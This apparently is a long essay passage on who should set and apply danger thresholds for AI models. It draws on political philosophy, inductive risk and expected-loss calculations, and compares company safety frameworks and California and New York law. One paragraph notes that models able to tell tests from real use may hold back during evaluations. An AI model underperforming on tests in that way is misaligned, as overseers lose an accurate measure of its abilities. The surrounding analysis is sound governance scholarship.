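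Viehoff also points out that rule by experts can mean that people must obey someone because she is an expert, or that experts should fill posts whose authority comes from elsewhere. Suppose a law creates a chief inspector of AI models, and the government appoints a weaker biologist instead of the best one. The inspector's orders are still binding, and the better biologist has at most a grievance. Viehoff doubts that experts have even a claim to such posts, but he sees nothing wrong with voters and lawmakers preferring experts for them.

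### Equality, blind deference and thinking in groups

Thomas Christiano's case for democracy would hold even if experts made somewhat better decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his view as requiring institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. An equal vote does this openly. Heron's chief executive might give full weight to the safety of every city resident, but the residents would have to take the company's word for it.

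In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont argues against blind deference, by which she means leaving decisions to people over whom one has no control. She accepts that citizens rely on others all the time, provided they can contest the decisions and get them changed. Her objection applies to a developer that launches Heron under a safety policy it can rewrite at will. It applies equally to a citizens' assembly with the power to approve the launch, because everyone not chosen by lottery would have to defer to the few who were.

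Hélène Landemore challenges the assumption that experts decide better in the first place. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a group whose members think differently can do better than a group of the ablest individuals, who tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror knows from his childhood in a slum how people handle a switchblade, and another notices marks on a witness's nose that suggest she wears glasses. She also relies on a theorem of the social scientist Scott Page about averaged guesses:

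squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

Suppose someone will get past Heron's filter after 50 weeks. Three of the company's engineers predict 56, 58 and 60 weeks, while three outsiders predict 30, 55 and 74. The engineers are more accurate individually, missing by an average of 8 weeks compared with about 16 for the outsiders. But the outsiders are more accurate as a group, because their average prediction is 53 weeks and the engineers' is 58. The outsiders' average squared error is about 334, and subtracting the variance of their predictions, about 325, leaves a squared error of only 9 for the group's average.

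The theorem is true of any set of numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the outsiders' errors will cancel. If all three had read the same alarming article and guessed 5, 10 and 12 weeks, their average would have been 9. Deliberation has a similar weakness, because the group must recognise the better idea when somebody offers it. The jurors could check the point about the glasses against their own memories of the witness, but an assembly of nurses, drivers and accountants may not know which of two explanations of a failed virus culture is right. Landemore's argument is therefore a good reason to bring police officers and hospital staff into discussions of how an attack might unfold, but a weaker reason to have them assess the laboratory work.

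In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that the United States had in effect adopted guardianship, his name for rule by a specially qualified minority, for nuclear strategy. A small circle of officials and advisers made choices that could kill millions, with hardly any influence from citizens. The usual defence was that the subject was too technical for the public. Dahl replied that guardians would need moral understanding and a reliable will to serve the general good as well as technical knowledge, and that training in weapons or strategy provides only the technical knowledge. Whether to threaten enemy cities with destruction is a moral question, and a physicist has no special competence to answer it. According to Rost, Dahl also thought that no identifiable group had ever shown the competence guardianship demands. His argument applies with more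 force to Heron, because nuclear planners at least answered to an elected president.

### Citizens' ends and experts' means

If technical knowledge and moral judgement are different, perhaps different people can supply them. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy and the trade-offs between them, and experts and officials work out how to achieve those aims. Citizens might decide that Heron should speed up medical research as much as possible while causing no more than ten expected deaths a year. Specialists would then determine what Heron can do and which safeguards would keep it within that limit.

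Christiano thinks citizens remain in charge only if experts pursue the aims that citizens chose, are good at finding effective means, and can be noticed when they fail. Citizens can't detect these failures alone, so he relies on chains of people whose knowledge overlaps. A legislator's adviser may know enough biology to question a biosecurity team, for example, and a journalist may know enough to question the adviser. Competition between parties and interest groups gives some of these people a motive to look for failures. Expert opinion also keeps policies that depend on discredited theories out of the debate.

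Heron's developer would not meet these conditions by itself. Its directors have duties to investors in addition to any aims the public has set, and few outsiders know enough about the model to check the developer's claims. A legal duty to pursue the public's aims and an agency with access to the model would bring the developer closer to meeting the conditions.

The main objection is that ends and means can't be fully separated. Suppose the specialists find that the cheapest way to keep within ten deaths is to check the passport of everyone who asks Heron about viruses. The check would shut out refugees without papers and create a register of people interested in pathogens. Citizens who cared about privacy hadn't listed it among their aims because nobody had told them it was at stake. They might also have accepted a slightly higher risk if they had known what lowering it would involve. People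 often discover what they want by learning what is possible, so experts who present a single plan have made some of the citizens' choices for them.

The division can withstand this objection if work passes back and forth between specialists and citizens. Specialists could return with several plans, such as passport checks, a weaker model for everyone, or access only through hospitals, and explain who would be worse off under each. That takes time, and the specialists still choose which plans the citizens see.

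### Choosing whom to believe

All of these arrangements require non-specialists to decide which specialists to trust. The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees, arguing that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think that one expert's reasons are better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third-party ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

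Laypeople can rarely assess technical arguments directly, but they can see how an expert fares against an opponent. If one side answers every objection and the other does not, that is some sign of greater knowledge, although Goldman warns that a fluent manner can mislead. A developer that publishes only its own conclusion gives laypeople no exchange to judge. Heron's developer could provide one by printing the reviewer's objection beside the biosecurity team's reply. A government institute that tests models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could act as the opponent, unless it had to keep its reasons secret for national security. An outside evaluator, whether a company or a charity, could do so only if its contract with the developer allowed it to publish.

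Agreement is worth less than it seems when experts depend on one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. In general, an evaluator's agreement that Heron is below its threshold is additional evidence only if

P(evaluator agrees | developer says "below", Heron is below) > P(evaluator agrees | developer says "below", Heron is above)

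Suppose the developer would report that Heron is below the threshold 90% of the time if that were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After hearing that report, someone who began with even odds should think it 75% likely to be true. If an evaluator that reruns the tests would agree with a correct report 80% of the time and with a mistaken one 20% of the time, its agreement raises the figure to about 92%. If the evaluator reads only the developer's summary and would agree 80% of the time either way, the figure stays at 75%. Agreement among five teams inside the company may also add little evidence if they share the same data and manager. A government institute adds most when it designs its own tests. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a mistake, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general.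 An evaluator that ran no tests might still add evidence if, for example, it had chosen carefully which developers to believe.

Credentials have the same weakness, because they record the approval of earlier experts. A doctorate in virology shows that a developer's employee understands viruses, but not that she can predict what a novice would achieve with Heron's help. AI model assessment is too new a field to have a well-established licence. A post at a government institute is slightly better evidence, because someone outside the company has assessed the person who holds it. An outside evaluator's reputation is less informative if it comes mainly from the developers who hire the evaluator.

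Evidence about interests is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Heron's developer has a similar interest in a favourable result. A government institute has no product to sell, but its minister may want to attract AI companies to the country. An evaluator that depends on developers for fees or access is like Goldman's expert witness, who testifies regularly for one side and needs to be hired again. The opposite bias is also possible. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and evaluators who raise money by warning of danger have a motive to find it.

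Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Laypeople can't now check a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Developers, institutes and evaluators can likewise build records the public can judge, for example by predicting that Heron's filter will hold for a year. The claim that Heron is below the threshold is much harder to check, since the absence of an attack may only mean that nobody tried. Institutes and outside evaluators also have short records, because they have existed for only a few years.

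Together, these signs favour a well-staffed government institute with its own tests and full access to the model, but only slightly if it keeps its findings secret. They would seldom justify relying on the developer's word alone. An evaluator with secure funding and the freedom to publish could be nearly as credible as the institute.

### What the developer would keep

All these theories would allow the developer to run its own tests, although Landemore's argument favours letting people with other backgrounds run them too.

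Raz, Viehoff and Christiano differ over the developer's determination that Heron is below the threshold. On Raz's theory, it should bind an official who couldn't do better alone and has good reason to know it. That authority would pass to a government institute once the institute judged more reliably. Viehoff would expect citizens to have reason to trust different experts, so he would deny that the developer's determination binds them all. Christiano could treat the determination as a question of means and leave it to the company, provided that the threshold had been set according to citizens' aims and others could check the result. He could also leave the company most choices about safeguards, but not a choice like the passport check.

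The developer's early knowledge gives it a good claim to halt a model on its own initiative. But a halt delays medicines that might help patients, so the claim lasts only until a public body can review the evidence.

Most of the theories would take the decision about release away from the company. Estlund, Christiano, Lafont and Dahl all give reasons for leaving it to a procedure that the public controls. Brennan would not want an ignorant legislature to decide, but nothing in his argument favours a company with money at stake over a competent agency. Wang would leave developers strong control over whether a dangerous capability reaches anyone. Raz's theory would give them that control only if every public body would decide worse, even with the developer's evidence, and if people could know this. A legislature could also choose to give developers the decision, under rules that it could later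 change. The company's right to decide would then come from the law, like that of Viehoff's office-holder, and its expertise would only explain why the legislature chose it.

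## The value judgements inside a danger threshold

Christiano would let specialists decide whether Heron crosses its threshold, provided citizens had chosen the aims behind the threshold. This assumes specialists can do so without deciding trade-offs that belong to citizens. Philosophers of science have doubted this since the 1950s because how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem known as inductive risk.

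### How sure a scientist has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgements are part of scientific reasoning. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compares testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. The people testing the drug should demand much more confidence, because a mistake could kill someone. Statistical theory doesn't determine how much confidence is enough. Researchers often use a 5% significance level, which allows one false alarm in every twenty tests where there is nothing to find, but Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about that figure.

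Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extended the argument to the earlier stages of research, where scientists choose methods and record data. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she points out that institutions handle the two kinds of error differently. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so that it misses very few who are. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it seldom convicts an innocent one. Doctors and judges can both be honest about the evidence and still set different thresholds for acting on it.

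Heron's biosecurity team thought the model was probably below its threshold, and a reviewer objected. They may have disagreed about the biology, or only about how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. An outsider reading the final report could hardly tell which.

Douglas says values are an important factor in such choices but do not determine them. Values can properly affect how much evidence the team demands, but not what the evidence shows. The revenue from a launch is no evidence that Heron is harmless, and a chief executive who told the team to find it harmless because a rival was about to launch would corrupt the finding.

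### A rule for withholding a model

A simple calculation shows the role of values. Let *p* be the probability that Heron is dangerous, *L* the loss if the developer releases it and it is dangerous, and *B* the benefit lost if the developer withholds it and it is safe. The other two outcomes count as no loss.

| | Heron is dangerous | Heron is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | *L* | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | *B* |

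The expected loss from releasing Heron is *pL*, and the expected loss from withholding it is (1 − *p*)*B*. The developer should therefore withhold it when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *L*) > *B*, so the rule is to withhold when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a public health official thinks that *L* is 99 times *B*, which makes her cut-off 1%. A cancer researcher thinks that *L* is only 9 times *B*, which makes his cut-off 10%. Both have read the test results and correctly put *p* at 5%. If *B* is one unit, the official expects to lose 4.95 units by releasing Heron and 0.95 by withholding it, so she would withhold it. The researcher expects to lose 0.45 units by releasing it and 0.95 by withholding it, so he would release it.

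If *p* were 0.5%, they would both release Heron, and if it were 20%, they would both withhold it. The difference in their values matters only while *p* lies between their cut-offs. Better tests can move *p* out of that range and so end some disputes that began as disputes about values.

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, although the developer would collect much of *B* while strangers would suffer most of *L*. Suppose the official is right that *L* is 99 times *B*, but the company counts all of *B* and only a tenth of *L*, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims in full. The company's cut-off then rises from 1% to about 9%, so it would release Heron at 5% even if its staff had assessed the evidence scrupulously.

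The rule also treats both decisions as final, but a developer that withholds Heron in March can release it in May. Reversing a release is harder, and how hard depends on the form of release. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a company can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but can't effectively recall one whose weights it has published. Suppose that another trial would settle whether Heron is dangerous, and that waiting for it would forfeit a twentieth of *B*. The researcher expects to lose 0.45 units by releasing now and at most 0.05 by waiting, so he ought to join the official in waiting. Real trials seldom settle the matter completely, but some delay may still be worthwhile.

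The rule also does not distinguish between one large disaster and many small harms with the same total. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, thought that people do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes his example of one person disabled for a year and 365 people each disabled for a day. The number of lost days is the same, but someone who values each individual's life as a whole will think the first case is worse. Including such concerns in *L* would require another value judgement.

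### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied Rudner's premise that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who act on it. In Heron's case, the developer would report that *p* is 5%, and a minister or parliament would supply *B* and *L*.

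Reporting a probability is also more practical, because several people may need the same finding for different purposes. A minister considering a public release has more to lose from a mistake than a hospital that wants to run Heron on a closed network. Given a probability, each can apply their own cut-off instead of relying on the single one behind a verdict of "below the threshold".

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Douglas agrees, and says that estimating uncertainty only pushes the value judgement back a level. This isn't convincing as a point of logic, because a person can be 5% confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes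 value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds.

The practical case is much stronger, and Douglas's best example comes from toxicology. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Classifying doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy makes it look safer and may leave people exposed. Researchers made this choice before anyone calculated a probability. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s found dioxin to be less potent, and Maine set weaker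 water-quality standards as a result.

Heron's graders face the same problem. They found no faultless plan in the uplift trial, but suppose that three of the twenty plans written with Heron contained only mistakes that a careful person might notice and correct. A grader more worried about missing a danger would have called those three plans workable, and an estimate of *p* based on three workable plans out of twenty would be higher than one based on none.

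Graders could mark doubtful cases and carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. This works when someone knows roughly how large the uncertainty is. Douglas cites studies that rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Evaluators face a similar difficulty with models that can distinguish a test from real use, because nobody knows how often a model has held back in tests.

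An adviser also has to put a conclusion in a form that other people can use. Heron's team might believe only that *p* is between 2% and 15%. If the minister wants one number, the researcher would release Heron if the team writes 5% but not if it writes 12%. The team can avoid some of this influence on the decision by reporting the whole range, but then the minister, who knows less than the team, has to choose a number.

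Jeffrey's proposal still improves on a bare verdict, provided that the developer also publishes the choices behind its estimate. Another group could then regrade the doubtful plans and see how much *p* changes. Rudner himself thought scientists would become more objective by being precise about their value judgements.

Douglas goes further and wants scientists to weigh the consequences of error themselves. She thinks the drawbacks of giving this task to outsiders would outweigh the benefits. Her view is persuasive for the hundreds of small choices in a trial, which no legislature could review, but much less so for the relative size of *B* and *L*. Outsiders can discuss that without laboratory training, and Heron's developer has a financial reason to get it wrong.

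### What it means to say "cannot rule out"

Heron's officer concluded that the company could not rule out the model having crossed the threshold. Several real developers have added safeguards for the same reason. Taken literally, "could not rule out" is almost uninformative, since by Rudner's argument no amount of testing completely rules anything out. In practice it must mean that *p* is above some cut-off, which the developer usually doesn't state.

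The phrase does indicate who bears the burden of proof. Uncertainty counts against release if the developer must treat Heron as dangerous unless it can show otherwise, but in favour of release if the developer need only say that it has found no proof of danger.

Raman and colleagues describe a statistical version of this choice. A developer can compare the threshold with its average estimate of uplift or with the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate on a harmless laboratory task. Ten of 100 volunteers succeed without Heron, and 14 of another 100 succeed with it. The estimated rise is 4 points, which is well below the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the developer can't rule out a rise of more than 10. If it had tested 400 people in each group and found the same success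 rates, the interval would have run from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, and the developer could have ruled out a rise of more than 10.

"Cannot rule out" may therefore reflect a small trial more than an alarming model. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. The choice of test also affects the company's incentives. If the company only has to show that the average is below the threshold, it gains little by paying for more volunteers. If the upper end of the interval must also be below the threshold, a small trial can delay the launch, which gives the company a reason to run a better one.

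Jeffrey would object that the phrase hides both the probability and the cut-off. A developer that thinks *p* is 2% and one that thinks it is 30% can use the same words. Giving a figure instead would help the minister, but Douglas's objection would apply to the figure, because the graders' choices and the team's assumptions about hidden abilities would already have affected it.

The phrase is also justified at a lower probability of danger when the consequence is a safeguard rather than withholding the model. Suppose that a filter would remove all the danger, and that the inconvenience to legitimate users would amount to a hundredth of *B*. The cancer researcher, who would withhold Heron only if *p* were above 10%, should want the filter whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. So a developer that treats a model as dangerous when deciding whether to add safeguards hasn't necessarily concluded that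 it is likely to be dangerous.

### Accepting some bad things

Even with a precise and honest value of *p*, someone still has to decide how much harm is worth accepting. In October 2026, Politico asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, where he disagreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. The article appeared before Stanciuc's outlet had seen the full interview.

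This is an acceptability judgement, so no evaluation could show that it is correct. Altman combined it with a forecast that people will do "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff" with AI, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. Events could prove that forecast wrong, but they couldn't by themselves settle how much harm would be too much.

The general principle is not very controversial. Societies accept road deaths for the sake of travel, and refusing every AI model that might help a fraudster would mean refusing nearly all of them. The exception is hard to apply because a developer can seldom show that the chance of a catastrophe is zero. Altman would still need a cut-off for the risks he calls unacceptable, which his remark doesn't include.

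Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make this choice. She adds that most people would refuse the trade, although the polls she cites ask about regulation, safety standards and a pause in development, not how much harm people would accept. Her objection that he lacks standing does not depend on the polls. In Walzer's terms, Altman is as free as anyone to argue for policy A, but unlike most people he can also carry it out himself. Withholding a model involves the same kind of judgement, since patients who might have benefited from it didn't agree to go without it.

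Khlaaf and Myers West argue more broadly that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over setting risk tolerances without democratic deliberation, and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards, particularly for military systems. They contrast this with Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts also decided what risk was acceptable.

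Starr's boundary applies Jeffrey's division of labour to politics, so it has the same weakness. Measuring a risk requires choices that affect the result. Starr also didn't keep strictly to the boundary himself. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his recommendation that the upper limit for deaths from nuclear power should match the risks of everyday life, at about one death a year for every 10,000 people. But recommending a limit to a government is considerably different from imposing one on the public. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is most convincing where a company both chooses the limit and acts on it.

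### A limit set by a public body

One remedy is for a public body to set the risk threshold and for experts to derive capability thresholds from it. Legislators would debate deaths and benefits, which they can understand, and biologists would work out how much help from a model would cause the maximum number of deaths allowed. In the first section's example, a limit of 10 extra deaths a year became a limit of 0.05 percentage points on the help Heron could give each group of attackers.

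That result came from assuming two attempted attacks a year and 10,000 deaths from each success. If *N* is the number of attempts a year and *K* the number of deaths from a successful one, the largest tolerable increase in the chance of success is

*d* = 10 / (*N* × *K*)

Suppose the experts can only estimate that there will be between one attempt every five years and twenty a year, and that a successful attempt would kill between a thousand and a million people. The lowest estimates make *d* 5 percentage points, and the highest make it 0.00005 percentage points, which is 100,000 times smaller. A biologist who picks a value from the middle of that range has largely chosen the capability threshold, even though parliament chose the 10 deaths. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line.

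The public body could reduce the experts' discretion by setting rules for their estimates as well as the limit. It could require them to use the cautious end of each range, or publish the attack scenarios they must assume. It would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together, because twenty models that each cause 10 expected deaths would together cause 200.

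Choosing the limit is also hard, because one designed for a danger that stays in one place can't simply be copied for a model that people can use anywhere. Starr's everyday standard of one death per 10,000 people a year sounds modest for those living near a power station, but it would permit 34,000 deaths a year if applied to everyone in a country of 340 million.

Raman and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, combine public limits with a preference for caution. Their recommendations followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define their own. The Berkeley group wants regulators to decide what severity of harm is acceptable to society and developers to keep their models within that limit. It also says the rules should be specific enough for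 different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. The range for *d* shows that this standard is demanding.

To allow for error, the group would set thresholds well below the level at which severe harm is expected. One suggestion is to set them halfway to a human expert's ability, especially for models whose weights the developer will publish. The group would also have some thresholds ignore safeguards, because it considered nearly all safeguards unreliable in early 2025. Heron, which beat specialists at laboratory troubleshooting, would be far over a halfway threshold on that test. A government that adopted the halfway threshold would gain a wide margin of safety, but it would also hold back models that might give an attacker little practical help.

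The group also warns against judging a new model only by the risk it adds to models already available. If each of twenty successive releases were 10% riskier than the one before, each increase would look small, but the last model would be nearly seven times as risky as the original.

Raman and colleagues propose setting thresholds through deliberation among companies, officials, academics and civil society. Such a group may notice harms that a company would miss, but drawing members from different organisations doesn't make it representative of the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose panels chosen largely by lot and describe different levels of power a panel might have. At the lowest level, it advises the company. Above that, its decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules fixed in advance, which they mention as a possibility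 for model releases. At higher levels, the decision is binding, and a set event, such as a planned launch, can trigger the process automatically.

Such a panel would be better placed to choose between the official's 99 and the researcher's 9 than to estimate *N* or *K*. It would need specialists to explain what each choice would mean for patients and potential victims. Ovadya and colleagues caution that binding a company to a badly informed panel's decision could be risky.

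## What company policies and laws say about who decides

A citizens' panel could choose how much risk Heron may pose, but only a law or a contract could make its choice binding. At the end of 2026, American law still left most of these decisions to developers. European officials could intervene, but they also let companies set many of the thresholds.

### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, still gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on development and release. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. The policy requires approval from both only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument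 that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months. It must disclose that it made each cut, and at least 200 employees see the full text and can object if the cuts hide something important. An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge the company's conclusions. Therefore, if Anthropic finds that no model crosses the threshold, it has no duty to have outsiders check that finding. The trust can still demand a review, and it approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

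OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process more loosely. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a board committee, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)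 reported that the company had begun rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, harmful manipulation and AI that could escape human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after one of its own governance bodies accepts the argument. It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not reduced.

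| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets and changes the thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves after consulting the trust | Advisory group recommends, leaders approve | The company |
| Who makes the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leaders, advised by the group | Internal governance bodies |
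| Who can overrule it | The board | The board | Nobody outside Google |
| What outsiders see | System cards, redacted risk reports, some outside reviews | System cards, some outside test results | Model cards and safety reports |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a board that could stop a release, but none of the three frameworks gives that power to anyone who represents the people a dangerous model might hurt.

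### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model was well short of every threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

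The company dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

That argument holds only if one developer's pause raises the risk from the others by more than the risk it removes. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other two above about 3%. That could happen if the company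 that stopped had been supplying the others with safety methods or pushing them to be careful. Anthropic asserts that a pause could have this kind of effect, but concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the change as a decision not to stop work on a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable one. This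 slightly oversimplifies the change, but neither promise covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, when a company would be most tempted to skimp on safety.

OpenAI reserved a similar right ten months earlier. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

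In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, which he thinks will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, considers the earlier approach of making specific commitments a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz concludes that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, "the central principle is trust".

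Flexibility can also lead a company to be more cautious than the rules require. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his explanation that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" and was not responding to any incident. The public had no right to demand the delay, although people may be safer because of it.

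### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and published a list of changes with each. Some of the changes affected the thresholds. In May, the company rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons to be similar to the narrow interpretation of the old threshold that it had used for Mythos Preview. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to replace expertise that a well-funded team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

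The new wording is clearer, and outsiders can argue about it as they couldn't about an unstated interpretation. But the company chose it after testing a model against the old wording. When a court interprets a statute narrowly, the legislature can restore the broader meaning, whereas here the same organisation both interprets and amends the rule.

The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier form of it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automated research is a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times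 as much computation for training and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, so effective computation grows 9-fold. Two years' progress in one year would multiply it by 81.

Under a July revision, Anthropic does not consider the threshold met if AI makes research much faster but other causes slow it enough to keep overall progress level. One could reasonably object that the model is equally capable whether or not other causes slow progress. Anthropic replies that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that level progress gives less reason to expect it.

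On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Its amended share prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this determination on expected future models and the general rate of progress rather than on what staff had observed in current models. According to a document dated the day before, the company thought its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, outside review is compulsory only if a particular model crosses the threshold, so it isn't clear that the November determination triggers it.

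### Laws that enforce the companies' own rules

Governments first asked companies to set thresholds voluntarily. At the 2024 Seoul summit, some companies agreed to define intolerable risks, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed, but its policy no longer contains an unconditional promise of this kind. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking the Seoul commitments.

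California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also follow the framework, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

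The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets the size of the harm at 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, the same scale Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes. It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, or how capable a model must be, before the developer has to act, so Heron's developer could comply by publishing a lenient threshold and keeping to it.

A company can also limit what becomes enforceable by writing a separate document for the regulator. Anthropic handles the Californian definitions in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May with a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. Some of OpenAI's internal practices go further than the law requires. A company might therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without violating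 SB 53. This arrangement makes some sense, because a company that risked a fine for missing any of its goals would set easier ones.

New York came closer to setting a danger level. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act nearer to California's law.

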